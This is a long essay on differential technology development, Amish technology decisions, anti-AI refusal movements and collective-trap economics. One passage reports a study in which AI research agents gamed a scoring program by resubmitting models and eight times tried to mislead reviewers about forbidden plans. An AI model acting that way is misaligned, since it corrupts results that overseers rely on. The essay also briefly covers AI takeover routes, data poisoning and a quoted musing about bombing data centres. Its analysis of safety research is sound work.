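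Vaccines are a little harder to classify as defensive, because a state that had secretly vaccinated its own soldiers could use a biological weapon more safely. A vaccine is most clearly defensive when everybody can get it. Vaccines also tend to arrive after the danger has begun. BioNTech and Pfizer needed almost 11 months from the publication of the Covid virus's genetic sequence to the first authorisation of their vaccine. Buterin hopes people could one day get a vaccine or other protection within a month of a pandemic's start.

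His evidence for premise 2 is mostly environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of research encouraged by concern about the climate. Steering AI may be harder because there is less time and the opposing interests have far more money. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has promoted a "def/acc" programme that pays founders of defensive start-ups their living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. Investments of this size can start useful projects, but they are tiny compared with Alibaba's planned spending on superintelligence and unlikely to change the order in which AI capabilities arrive.

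### AI that finds flaws in software

An AI system that finds flaws in software is equally useful to a defender who wants to repair them and an attacker who wants to exploit them. Nobody can tell whether such a tool is protective just by examining it, because that depends on who uses it first and how thoroughly. If a program has five flaws and an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developer's AI removes four of the flaws before release, the chance falls to 10 per cent. But in a neglected program with 50 flaws, the attacker is almost certain to find at least one.

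Buterin expects defenders to win. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto*, he argued in September that an AI able to prove hard mathematical theorems could also prove that a program is secure. Such a proof would rule out every flaw of a certain kind, including flaws that nobody had thought to look for. But someone first has to define "secure", and Buterin concedes that the definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something. (He keeps almost 90 per cent of his wealth in cryptocurrency, so he is betting on his own forecast, but he also has a reason to reassure other investors.)

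Systems already in use are a harder problem. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that in early December the American government and eight large technology companies called for a rapid switch to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Their statements followed recent advances in cryptography whose details were still unclear. Zvi thinks some discoveries of this kind could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models were not well ahead of the rest. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues for spreading AI widely, because the people who run websites and infrastructure need good tools to protect those systems. Giving defenders a head start of a few months might satisfy both concerns, but somebody would have to decide who counts as a defender.

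### AI that does alignment research

If superintelligence is close, alignment research may be the most important protective technology. If AI systems could do this research, it might keep up with capabilities. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an August study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme.

Researchers chose ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and obeying disguised requests for harmful help. For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, sharing their findings between attempts. The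 agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

Each method's score on a test was

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

where 1 is a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean across three to five tests, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and nothing on the third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 60 per cent.

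For all ten behaviours, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further study kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who covered seven of the behaviours and had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

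Another experiment came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent on a test of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the test covered only those ten behaviours.

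Monitors also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for cheating. In most of these cases an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They warn that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that other agents might try harder.

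The results show that AI can improve behaviour that researchers already know how to measure. They show much less about unknown failures, because without a test the agents have no measure to improve. Some failures may also appear only when an AI works for days, so each experiment would take far longer than 30 minutes. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment could improve more slowly than capability even if AI speeds up both. That would make premise 3 false in the case where it matters most.

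*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and two others, argues that even honest agents could produce research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices. Developers would then build the next system in the false belief that it was safe. Adding reviewers may not solve this, because they may share the same blind spot. If ten reviewers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of missing an error, all ten will miss it about six times in a million, but if they share a blind spot, the chance remains 30 per cent.

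### Protective work that speeds up AI

Safety research can also make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly from safety researchers, including Paul Christiano. OpenAI later used it to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT. The agents in the Anthropic study could have a similar effect, because they try to raise whatever score researchers choose. A company could use them to improve capabilities by replacing the tests for deception with tests of programming.

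Alignment research can be worthwhile even if it also speeds up dangerous AI. A project that brought alignment forward by six months and dangerous AI forward by two would still gain four months. If the figures were reversed, the project would be counterproductive. Researchers rarely publish an estimate of either effect.

### Defence against a superintelligence

Buterin thinks the main ways an AI could take over are hacking computers, creating a plague and manipulating people, and his defences cover all three. They would make the world safer from criminals and moderately capable AI, but they might fail against a superintelligence that found a route nobody had listed. In *The Problem*, written for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that AI may also pass quickly through the human level, the stage at which defenders could still learn from its attacks. In the board game Go,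 AI went within a year from never having won a match against a professional to never losing one against the best. Even if progress elsewhere is slower, the comparison is worrying because rebuilding a power grid takes much longer than training a game-playing program.

Buterin agrees that people using ordinary tools could not match a superintelligence. In 2023 he proposed that humans merge with AI, first through devices that connect brains to computers and eventually perhaps by copying minds onto machines. He admits that the later stages "get weird". They would also have to arrive before superintelligence, which would require brain surgery to advance very quickly.

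The computer scientist Boaz Barak hopes that aligned AI systems could stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Zvi objects in *Being Against Handoverism* that this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak knows no good way to set or enforce one. If Zvi is right, differential development would depend on a slowdown in the final stages and could not replace one.

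### What each side has to give up

Both accelerationists and decelerationists can claim d/acc. Buterin wants most technology sooner and calls his view "a subspecies of e/acc", but d/acc would also hold back dangerous AI and include an emergency brake. The physicist Michael Nielsen liked this breadth, observing in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that Buterin's essay combines ideas people often think are in tension.

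An accelerationist who takes this position has to give up the belief that markets alone will steer technology in the right direction. In February, Buterin contrasted his approach with "undifferentiated acceleration" (quoted in Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure*, 2026). In practice, the accelerationist must let some AI research go more slowly than investors would like and accept chips that somebody else can switch off.

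To accept this approach, a decelerationist has to stop treating slower progress as good in itself and count a delayed vaccine as a loss. Buterin's version also requires a distrust of central control, which is difficult for anyone who wants a treaty like MIRI's. He has some sympathy for delay, though. In nine small polls he ran in 2023, a majority in each preferred delaying highly advanced AI by ten years to letting one group monopolise it. His respondents were not a representative sample of the public, but the result suggests that some technology enthusiasts fear concentrated power more than delay.

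### Calling a favoured project defensive

Differential development typically fails when people call any project they like defensive. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could reduce other dangers and humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually. This reasoning treats the most dangerous technology in the debate as protective. Bostrom also thought equal advances in attack and defence were an advantage if "responsible" countries made them, but most governments consider themselves responsible.

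Buterin conceded in 2023 that he could be "justifiably accused of shoehorning" for labelling as defence some tools that help people reach agreement. He has since criticised AI companies for a more serious version of this mistake. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) attacks a plan that Scott Alexander wants to keep available, in which careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can and then use their lead to make it safe. Buterin considers this the same plan as an openly nationalistic race, because both assume that the good side should get there first.

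Buterin prefers to spread defensive capacity and access to open-weight AI, which anyone can download, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). But attackers can use these models too, so open-weight AI fits the decentralised part of d/acc better than the defensive part.

One way to check whether a project is protective is to ask whether its supporters would be glad to see a rival complete it. Americans can welcome Chinese air filters and vaccines, since reducing infections in Shanghai also reduces them in Chicago. They can mostly welcome Chinese alignment research too, although it might make a dictator's AI more obedient. An American lead in superintelligence usually fails this check, because the people who call it defensive would seldom welcome a Chinese lead.

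## Communities that choose which technologies to accept

Some communities choose technologies only for themselves, whereas differential development means choosing on everyone's behalf. The best known are the Amish, Christians whose churches go back to a reform movement in Switzerland and Alsace in the 1690s. Nearly all Amish now live in the United States and Canada, where they travel by horse and buggy. For more than a century they have decided together which machines to accept, so there is a long record of how withdrawal works when a whole group practises it.

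### How an Amish church decides

The Amish worry most about technology that makes people independent of one another, according to the historian Nolt in *You hold the whole world in your hand*. They do not avoid machines merely because they are modern. After several visits, Kelly (2010) called them "ingenious hackers and tinkerers" in *Lessons of Amish Hackers*.

Each congregation, or church district, sets its own rules. Members call these rules the Ordnung, German for "order", and pass them on mostly by word of mouth. The rules cover clothing and leisure as well as machines.

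A decision usually starts with a trial. Drawing on Kelly, Newport writes in *Approach Technology Like the Amish* that an enthusiast asks the bishops for permission to try a new device, and they usually agree. Nolt describes a less orderly process, in which people experiment wherever no rule clearly applies. They may continue for months or years before the church accepts the practice or asks them to stop.

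Meanwhile the other members watch how the device affects family and church life. Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises research on the Amish by Jameson Wetmore, quotes a minister who says they ask how an invention will affect them "as a people, as a community, as a church". The Amish worried that car owners would show off to their neighbours and that families would scatter, whereas an engineer might compare a car with a buggy by speed and cost. Showing off is harder with buggies, which all go at about 10 to 12 miles an hour.

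Members make the formal decision twice a year, when they review the Ordnung before taking communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, though only men lead the church. A bishop can't decide for the others, but he controls the agenda, so he can delay a change or overlook one that is already under way. Anyone who wants to change a rule has to make the case for it. According to Elizabethtown College's *Regulations*, members promise at baptism to obey the Ordnung, and the church may discipline or excommunicate those who break the promise.

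Many decisions end in a compromise. In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones. Gossip over the lines caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910 the households disconnected their phones. But a phone was sometimes useful, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. Business owners later moved phones closer to their shops. Some still advertise 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning as the best time to call, because they stand by an outdoor phone then.

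Other compromises are similar, though the details vary from church to church.

| Technology | What members feared | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Home telephone | Gossip, less talk face to face | A shared booth away from the house |
| Car | Scattered families, showing off | Hiring a non-Amish driver |
| Mains electricity | An easy route to every other appliance | Batteries, propane, tools that run on compressed air |
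| Mobile phone | Private messages, the internet | A bulky phone that a building crew shares |
| Computer | The internet, games | A "plain computer" with office programs and no connection |

In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, Ems, who spent three years studying Amish communities, describes a settlement that sent out about 100 building crews a day. Many members already had mobile phones, but several ministers feared that private texts would encourage affairs and that smartphones would bring in pornography. The settlement's bulky replacement is an ordinary landline phone that connects to the mobile network through a black box and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. It cannot send texts or reach the internet, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation.

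Some churches reject even a compromise. Allen Hoover, the Mennonite who makes the plain computer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he sells about 400 a year, but that some communities banned it for being too close to a normal computer.

Members don't always keep the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it. She sees this as room to adapt rather than hypocrisy, because families and churches keep discussing how to use such things properly. Her view may fit a builder who leaves his phone in the van, but when many people quietly break the same rule, the community is no longer deciding about the technology together.

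### What the Amish do about AI

Some Amish people already use AI. Erik German reported on them for New York magazine from Holmes County, Ohio, and QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026) excerpts his article. Daniel Wengerd, a minister there, used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife. His congregation forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access.

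Most uses are duller, such as emails, contracts and spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, Daniel's cousin, runs a metalworking company with about 30 employees. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Harrison Dupré quotes him as saying that if he had only a fax machine and voicemail, "I'd have to shut my doors." The people German interviewed keep their internet use almost entirely to the workplace. A 19-year-old cousin, John, said he can't lie in bed for half an hour asking a chatbot questions, because he has no access to one at home.

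Few Amish people seem to have gone even this far, so the headlines about the Amish embracing AI are exaggerated. The historian Marcus Yoder estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access, and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* applies his estimates to a settlement of about 40,000 people and gets a couple of thousand users at most. Many of the users German describes belong to one extended family. Yoder's figures are only one man's estimates, however.

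Another member of the family, Lewis Wengerd, needed information about an excavating machine when he had no computer nearby, so he called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. A church that bans smartphones to keep out the internet may not keep out AI, since a caller could reach it even from the phone booth at the end of the lane. Rules about devices work best when each device does only a few things. For AI, a church might need rules about purposes instead. It could allow members to use a chatbot to check a contract but not to get advice on a marriage. However, neighbours would find it much harder to see what someone uses a chatbot for than to see which devices they use.

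### Amistics

In Neal Stephenson's science fiction novel *Seveneves* (2015), "Amistics" means a culture's choices about which technologies to adopt. Stephenson derived the word from "Amish", but he argues that every culture makes such choices, often without noticing. A culture that accepted nearly every technology after careful thought would also be practising Amistics.

Brian Boyd's *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, published in The New Atlantis, argues for applying the idea to AI. Boyd thinks a community should first decide what kind of life it wants and then ask which kinds of AI would help. He thinks people usually do the reverse, letting a technology develop and working out its ethics afterwards. He doubts that AI companies can make these decisions for everyone, because they claim to speak for all humanity, and people don't agree about what a good life is. He objects equally to critics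 who speak for the oppressed, because he expects their approach to produce an endless fight over who controls the system.

His best evidence that groups can do better comes from parents. It is much easier to refuse a child a smartphone if the child's friends don't have one either. The child's social life suffers when one family refuses alone, but twenty families at the same school can avoid most of that harm by refusing together.

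Boyd admits that many people do not belong to any group coherent enough to decide. Even the head of a school district may answer to too many people with different ideas about education. He suggests building several AI systems, each based on a tradition such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism. These might give people better answers than a single system for everyone. But the Amish decide largely by asking each other, and these systems would tempt people to ask the machine what their tradition teaches instead.

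Some decisions are also too large for any community to make. Boyd wants a complete ban on weapons that choose and kill targets by themselves, but he can only advise readers to pressure their representatives. Amistics helps people decide how far to take part in AI, but gives them no way to change how fast the rest of the world develops it.

### Kingsnorth's case for refusing the Machine

The English writer Paul Kingsnorth is less optimistic about choosing well. He was a road protester at 21, spent years in the environmental movement and later became an Orthodox Christian. He now lives in rural Ireland. In *Against the Machine* (2025) he argues, in outline:

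1. Modern technology is a single system, the Machine, with a direction of its own.
2. It wears away attachment to place, prayer and people's ability to govern themselves.
3. Attempts to reform it from within make it stronger.
4. So people who want to keep those things must refuse it.

On his website, Kingsnorth defines the Machine as a "techno-industrial culture" that is remaking people in its own image. Nick Land described technology in similar terms but welcomed where it was heading. In the interview *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (Sayers, 2025), Kingsnorth compares the system to a fishing net that closes so gradually that the fish don't notice. His examples include London cafés where customers have to scan a QR code to see the menu. Each change is trivial, but together they make it harder to live without a phone.

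Amish experience gives premise 1 some support. Amish churches refuse mains electricity mainly because a house with sockets in every room is ready for any appliance. Mobile phones became much harder to control once they included cameras and the internet. But churches have also separated technologies that usually come together. Nolt visited districts whose members gave up mobile phones and accepted a wireless home phone that could make calls but not send texts or use data. If technology were a single system in the strict sense, they could not have accepted calls without texts and data.

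To support premise 2, Kingsnorth says that most cultures rest on "four Ps", people, place, prayer and the past. He thinks modern societies have replaced them with consumerism, ideology and technology. Many people do live far from their relatives and pray less than their grandparents did. But technology is only one cause, and it sometimes helps families stay close, as when emigrants talk to their parents by video every week.

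Premise 3 reflects his disappointment with environmentalism. He came to believe that a movement that began by defending wild places was now covering them with wind turbines and solar panels. He told Sayers that even destroying data centres would not be enough, because people who saw the world the same way would build more.

Yet some reforms have clearly worked, such as the ban on lead in petrol. Kingsnorth could answer that cleaner petrol made cars more acceptable and so strengthened the Machine. But if making a technology less harmful always counts as strengthening the Machine, no reform could be evidence against premise 3. Effective accelerationists protect their view in a similar way when they treat every disappointment as a reason to go faster.

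### Raw and cooked refusal

Kingsnorth distinguishes two kinds of refusal, using terms from the political scientist James C. Scott. Scott's *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009) is about people who lived in the hills of Southeast Asia, beyond the control of the valley kingdoms. Chinese officials called such people "cooked" if they had come partly under imperial rule and "raw" if they had not. Scott argued that many habits that looked primitive were ways of avoiding taxes and conscription. For example, hill farmers moved often and grew root crops, which tax collectors could not easily find or carry away.

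Kingsnorth's "cooked" refuser stays in ordinary society but sets limits. Kingsnorth's own limits include not scanning QR codes and never using AI. A "raw" refuser leaves the network altogether and never touches a screen again, which Kingsnorth admits he has not done.

Scott wrote that his account of the hill people made little sense after the Second World War, because roads, aircraft and telephones had given governments access to the hills. Someone who goes off the grid in Ireland today still needs a title to the land and still lives under the state's laws. A person can give up almost all technology, but doing so no longer puts them beyond the reach of people who use it.

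Kingsnorth also associates the raw refuser with bombing data centres. When Sayers pressed him, he said people should "probably" both bomb them and learn to see the world differently, then added that he didn't know. He accepts destroying a technology only if nobody is harmed. That condition would be very hard to meet because hospitals and emergency services depend on data centres. Sabotage also differs from withdrawal because it forces one person's refusal on everyone else.

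### Radical monopoly

Refusing a technology also becomes harder as other people adapt to it. The social critic Ivan Illich explained why in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) with the idea of a radical monopoly. Unlike an ordinary monopoly, in which one company sells all the cars, a radical monopoly exists when people cannot reach work or the shops without a car, whoever made it. Living without the tool is then still legal but no longer a real option.

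Illich calculated that the typical American man of the early 1970s gave more than 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the time he spent earning the money to pay for it. He covered about 7,500 miles in that time, or less than 5 miles an hour, which is not much faster than walking. But he could not save those hours by walking instead, because the city had spread out and his job was now too far away.

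The Amish have met the same problem in business. Ems describes a furniture maker whose customers had gradually moved all their ordering online. He stayed in business by using a service that turns emails into faxes, which is slow and works only as long as somebody finds it worthwhile to run. Ian Wengerd's remark about having to shut his doors suggests that for some companies the old methods are no longer enough. AI would become a radical monopoly if, for example, employers stopped accepting job applications from people who did not use an AI agent.

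Illich's idea supports Kingsnorth's picture of a closing net without requiring the Machine to have a will or even a direction. Town planners, shops and employers only have to assume that everyone has the tool. But Illich concluded that communities should set political limits on powerful tools, such as holding transport to about the speed of a bicycle. In Hirschman's terms this is voice, and a community that relies only on exit will find it harder every year to refuse.

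### Objections to Kingsnorth

In a 2026 essay for the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, Ian Harber points out that Kingsnorth uses Substack to publish his attacks on the Machine, writes on a computer and answers readers by email. Kingsnorth replies that people can "use the Machine against itself" to find others who feel the same and to learn skills that let them refuse more of it.

The charge of hypocrisy leaves most of Kingsnorth's argument intact, since a smoker can be right about the dangers of smoking, but it is a problem for premise 3. If working within the system strengthens it, a popular newsletter on a commercial platform should strengthen it too. Kingsnorth could say that using a tool to escape the system is different from using it to improve the system, but then his readers' dependence on the internet should fall over time. They could check for themselves whether it does.

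Harber also objects that "AI" covers too many things for one rule. He agrees that pastors should not let chatbots write their sermons, but sees nothing dehumanising in letting an AI agent reorganise a spreadsheet, and he hopes that agents will let people spend less time at screens. A blanket refusal gives up such benefits, but it is simple to keep. Kingsnorth told Sayers that people who don't draw lines get "sucked in". Amish builders, for example, adopted mobile phones in the early 1990s as a slight variation on the landlines that churches already allowed, and the internet arrived on the same devices years later.

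In *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, his review of the book for The New Atlantis, Charles Carman makes the more basic complaint that it is unclear what Kingsnorth means by the Machine. Different essays describe it as a human impulse towards control, a new god, the economy, the growth of cities and liberal culture. Carman argues that if any desire for control is a sign of the Machine, then practically everything people do is part of it. He cannot even tell whether Kingsnorth would include formal logic. He still warns against dismissing the book, comparing humanity to a woman who suspects that someone is slowly poisoning her and who would die if she waited for proof.

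People who suspect that a technology is harmful have good reason to act early, but they also need a way to decide what to give up. Kingsnorth's four Ps could help. A family could ask whether each device would weaken its ties to people, place, prayer and the past, much as an Amish church asks about family and congregation. The family could use this test without believing in the Machine, however, and it might accept some AI, which Kingsnorth says he never will.

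### What the Amish example proves

The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which studies the Amish, estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. According to the college's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), families have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults. A community in a rich country can therefore refuse television, cars and high school and still keep most of its young people.

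However, the growth comes almost entirely from births. Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* reports that only several dozen outsiders have joined. If couples have five children and 85 per cent of them stay, each generation is about 2.1 times as large as the one before, ignoring early deaths and people who never marry. If couples had two children and the same share stayed, each generation would be 15 per cent smaller. With five children per couple, the Amish could lose 60 per cent of their children to the outside world and still keep their numbers steady. An AI-free community of families with one or two children would need to recruit constantly, which the Amish have not shown to be possible.

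The Amish also share a faith that gives them a reason to accept a decision they dislike. An Amish woman who loses a vote about phones still believes that yielding to the church is part of following Jesus. The Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* argues that families may need a community to keep refusing unhelpful technology. That seems right, but a group whose members share only a dislike of AI would be fragile and might split over whether to allow the first useful exception, such as a medical program that detects cancer early.

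The rest of society protects the Amish and does some of their work. They refuse military service and rely on the American state for defence. Congress has exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security since 1965. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The court stressed the community's three centuries of history and said that a personal or philosophical rejection of modern values would not have been enough, so a new secular community that refused AI could not count on the same treatment. Word on Fire, a Catholic publisher, notes that the Amish also rely on outsiders to drive delivery trucks and build web pages, which they could not do if everyone lived as they do.

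The growth of the Amish population is making separation harder. Peaceful Societies (2017) explains that large families have run short of farmland around Lancaster County, so many young people move away or go into business, where they have more use for computers and phones. The Amish case is good evidence that people can live well with much less technology than their neighbours, as long as those neighbours leave them alone. It is much weaker evidence about whether strangers could form such a community from nothing, or whether an existing one would survive superintelligence.

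### Control of members and the price of entry

Communities that refuse technology can control their members in the name of purity. In 2014 an Amish businessman told a group of young people in Lancaster County that individuals cannot make consistently good choices alone, and that phones are dangerous because they make choices private. People who struggle to put their phones down may sympathise, but the same argument would justify reading other people's letters. Sharing a phone where everyone can overhear calls discourages affairs, but it also makes it harder for a wife whose husband beats her to ask for help.

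Ems acknowledges other drawbacks of Amish life, including limited schooling and medicine, strict roles for men and women, and the devastating effect of shunning on people the church has expelled. These drawbacks make the high retention rate hard to interpret. Some people stay because they are happy, but others may stay because they have only an eighth-grade education and would lose their families if they left. Justice William Douglas argued in *Yoder* that the court should have asked the children what they wanted.

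The Amish have some protection against this danger. They baptise only people who are old enough to choose, and those who disagree with their church can sometimes move to another Amish settlement. The Amish founded 43 settlements in the past year, and a common reason for starting one is to resolve a quarrel within a church. A new community could go further by giving every child enough schooling to earn a living elsewhere and by letting former members visit their families. It would probably lose more people, but those who stayed would be there by choice.

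Refusing a technology can also become a privilege of the well-off. Harber asks how many people could afford to buy land and live from it. The Amish show that a community doesn't have to be rich, but they started with cheap farmland and generations of experience, and newcomers would have to buy land at today's prices. Poorer parents also have little chance to refuse chatbots if the free school relies on them and the school with human teachers charges high fees.

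The Amish can afford to refuse some technologies largely because they share the costs of doing so. Several households use one phone booth, and neighbours rebuild a burnt barn for free. In a group of professionals who each buy land and live on savings from their old careers, members share much less, so anyone whose money ran out would probably have to leave.

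## Individual refusal and the cost of opting out

Most people who object to AI have no church to share the burden of refusing it, so they have to refuse alone. What they can achieve depends on what they refuse. A person can stop using AI, withhold data or art from it, refuse to work on it, or buy goods made without it. Nobody has to do all four. An illustrator might stop AI companies from copying her drawings but still ask a chatbot to check her tax return.

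### Four kinds of refusal

People who stop using AI can protect their own skills and habits and keep their questions out of a company's records, but they have much less effect on the company. The novelist Andrea Bartz argues in *Exactly how to resist generative AI* that using the products enriches companies that exploit people and the planet. Paying customers do enrich AI companies, but only by small sums. If a million people each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, the industry would lose $240 million a year, while the budget for Alibaba's plan to build superintelligence is more than 200 times that amount.

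Withholding data works best for protecting one person's work. Developers may train an image model on several billion pictures, so it would hardly change if one illustrator removed a thousand. But it would probably get worse at imitating her, because few other pictures show her style. The Straits Times' *The hottest Gen Z tech trend?* (2026) reports that some groups go further and teach people to "poison" their data. Nightshade, a free program from the University of Chicago, alters a picture so slightly that people barely notice, but a model trained on enough such pictures might learn to draw a cat when someone asks for a dog. In 2025 other researchers built a tool that recognised more than 99 per cent of the pictures Nightshade had altered and could undo much of the damage.

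Withholding also comes too late for work that companies have already copied. Authors achieved more by suing. Bartz was the lead plaintiff in a case that Anthropic settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Skilled workers can end their company's involvement in an AI project if enough of them refuse to work on it, but other companies may take over the work. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. In response, Google let the contract lapse, but the military continued the project with other companies, including Palantir.

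Buying human-made goods supports people whose work AI might replace, if buyers can tell which goods are human-made. Since 2025 the Authors Guild has offered American writers a "Human Authored" mark, but it relies on the writer's word. If readers paid more for marked books, dishonest writers would have more reason to claim the mark. Readers also can't check the programmer Alice Cecile's statement in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* (2026) that she typed every word herself and pasted in the dashes by hand.

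### The refusal movement of 2026

The Summer of Ludd, a free festival, ran in New York from 28 June to 5 July. Its organisers advertised it with street posters and more than 15,000 printed guides, according to TGCOM24's *Il luddismo è tornato così cool da meritarsi un suo festival*. They stay anonymous and speak in public through a blue cloth puppet named Gowanus. LiFO's *Στη Νέα Υόρκη, η Gen Z κλείνει το κινητό* reports that a few hundred people watched an early event, a play about the Luddites in Tompkins Square Park. The festival banned phones, photographs and video. Its programme included mending clothes, dating without apps, short-wave radio and action on data centres, so AI was only one of its targets.

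A reporter for The Free Press had to register online for the festival's Luddite Conference, and found people in the lobby looking at their phones. Attendees agreed that something should be done about technology, but nobody seemed sure what. The guides show how widely the organisers advertised, not how many people came. A few hundred people at one performance is a small crowd for a city of more than eight million, though the organisers chose to keep the festival fairly small by refusing to advertise online.

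The AI Resist List, launched on 20 May, is a public database of opposition to the AI industry. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) describes how researchers and journalists in seven time zones built it with support from groups including the Distributed AI Research Institute. They sort the entries into four overlapping kinds: resisting, refusing, reclaiming and reimagining. Nearly six in ten entries tied to a region come from what Molnar calls the Global Majority, roughly the world outside the rich West.

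Much of the list consists of protests and demands rather than withdrawal. It includes a lawsuit over a data centre in New Mexico and a letter from more than 1,000 Amazon employees about the climate, surveillance and their lack of a say. The Data Labelers Association in Nairobi has almost 900 members, who prepare the data that companies use to train AI and want better conditions but are not refusing to do the work. In one of the more unusual entries, residents of Quilicura, a working-class district near Santiago in Chile, spent 12 hours answering questions on a website that looked like a chatbot. They dealt with 25,000 prompts from 68 countries, or about 35 a minute. This was effective as theatre, but it could hardly replace a chatbot that millions of people use every day.

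Companies have noticed the demand for products without AI. The Straits Times reports that the search engine DuckDuckGo's "no AI" version gained traffic after Google announced it was building AI into its main search engine. Hobbyists have also started making "cyberdecks", small home-built computers, and some explicitly want to keep theirs free of AI. Back Market, which sells refurbished electronics, said its iPod sales rose almost 50 per cent in 2025. Some buyers may be refusing AI, but others probably just want to listen to music without adverts. About 169,000 people a week visit a Reddit forum on digital minimalism, according to Harvard Gazette's *You take AI, I'll take my iPod (if I can find it)*, though visiting an online forum involves little withdrawal from technology.

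Few people go as far as the programmer Chad Whitacre, who announced in August that he was leaving technology, including open-source software, to live offline. Willison (2026) reproduces part of his typewritten letter, in which he calls AI "the last straw". Whitacre compares himself to islanders near India who kill outsiders who land. He thinks they preserve a way of life that others may need again. This is reasonable, since skills can disappear when nobody practises them, but one person living offline preserves little unless he also teaches someone else.

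### What users would pay for everyone to leave

A collective trap is a product that people use because others do, though many would prefer that nobody had it. The economists Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023 to measure whether TikTok and Instagram fit this description. The *American Economic Review* published their study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, in 2025.

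The researchers first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. To encourage honest answers, they used random offers. If a student wanted $50 and the offer was $60, she would receive $60 for leaving. If the offer was $40, she would keep her account. Exaggerating could only make her miss an offer she would have accepted.

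The researchers then asked each student about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own. Students could offer to pay for this or ask to be paid to accept it. The researchers said they would deactivate the accounts if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students. The average answers below include figures from their later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

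| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users want, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users want, if others are also offered money to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay, for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

The difference between leaving alone and leaving together comes from the cost of being left out. In the study's framework,

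payment wanted to leave alone = value of the platform's existence − value of being a non-user while others use it

The average value of TikTok's existence is −$24. The equation then gives 55 = −24 − (−79), so being the only person without TikTok is $79 worse than living on a campus where nobody has it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. People who wanted a platform gone but still used it most often gave fear of missing out as their reason. The researchers found no such trap for map apps, which only 5 per cent of respondents wanted to disappear.

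Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Sixty per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would pay for everyone on campus to leave the platform for four weeks. When the researchers asked directly about a world without the platform, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users preferred it. The two questions are different, but the reversal is a reason not to rely on any one percentage. Many students who began the surveys declined to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have been keener to quit than other users.

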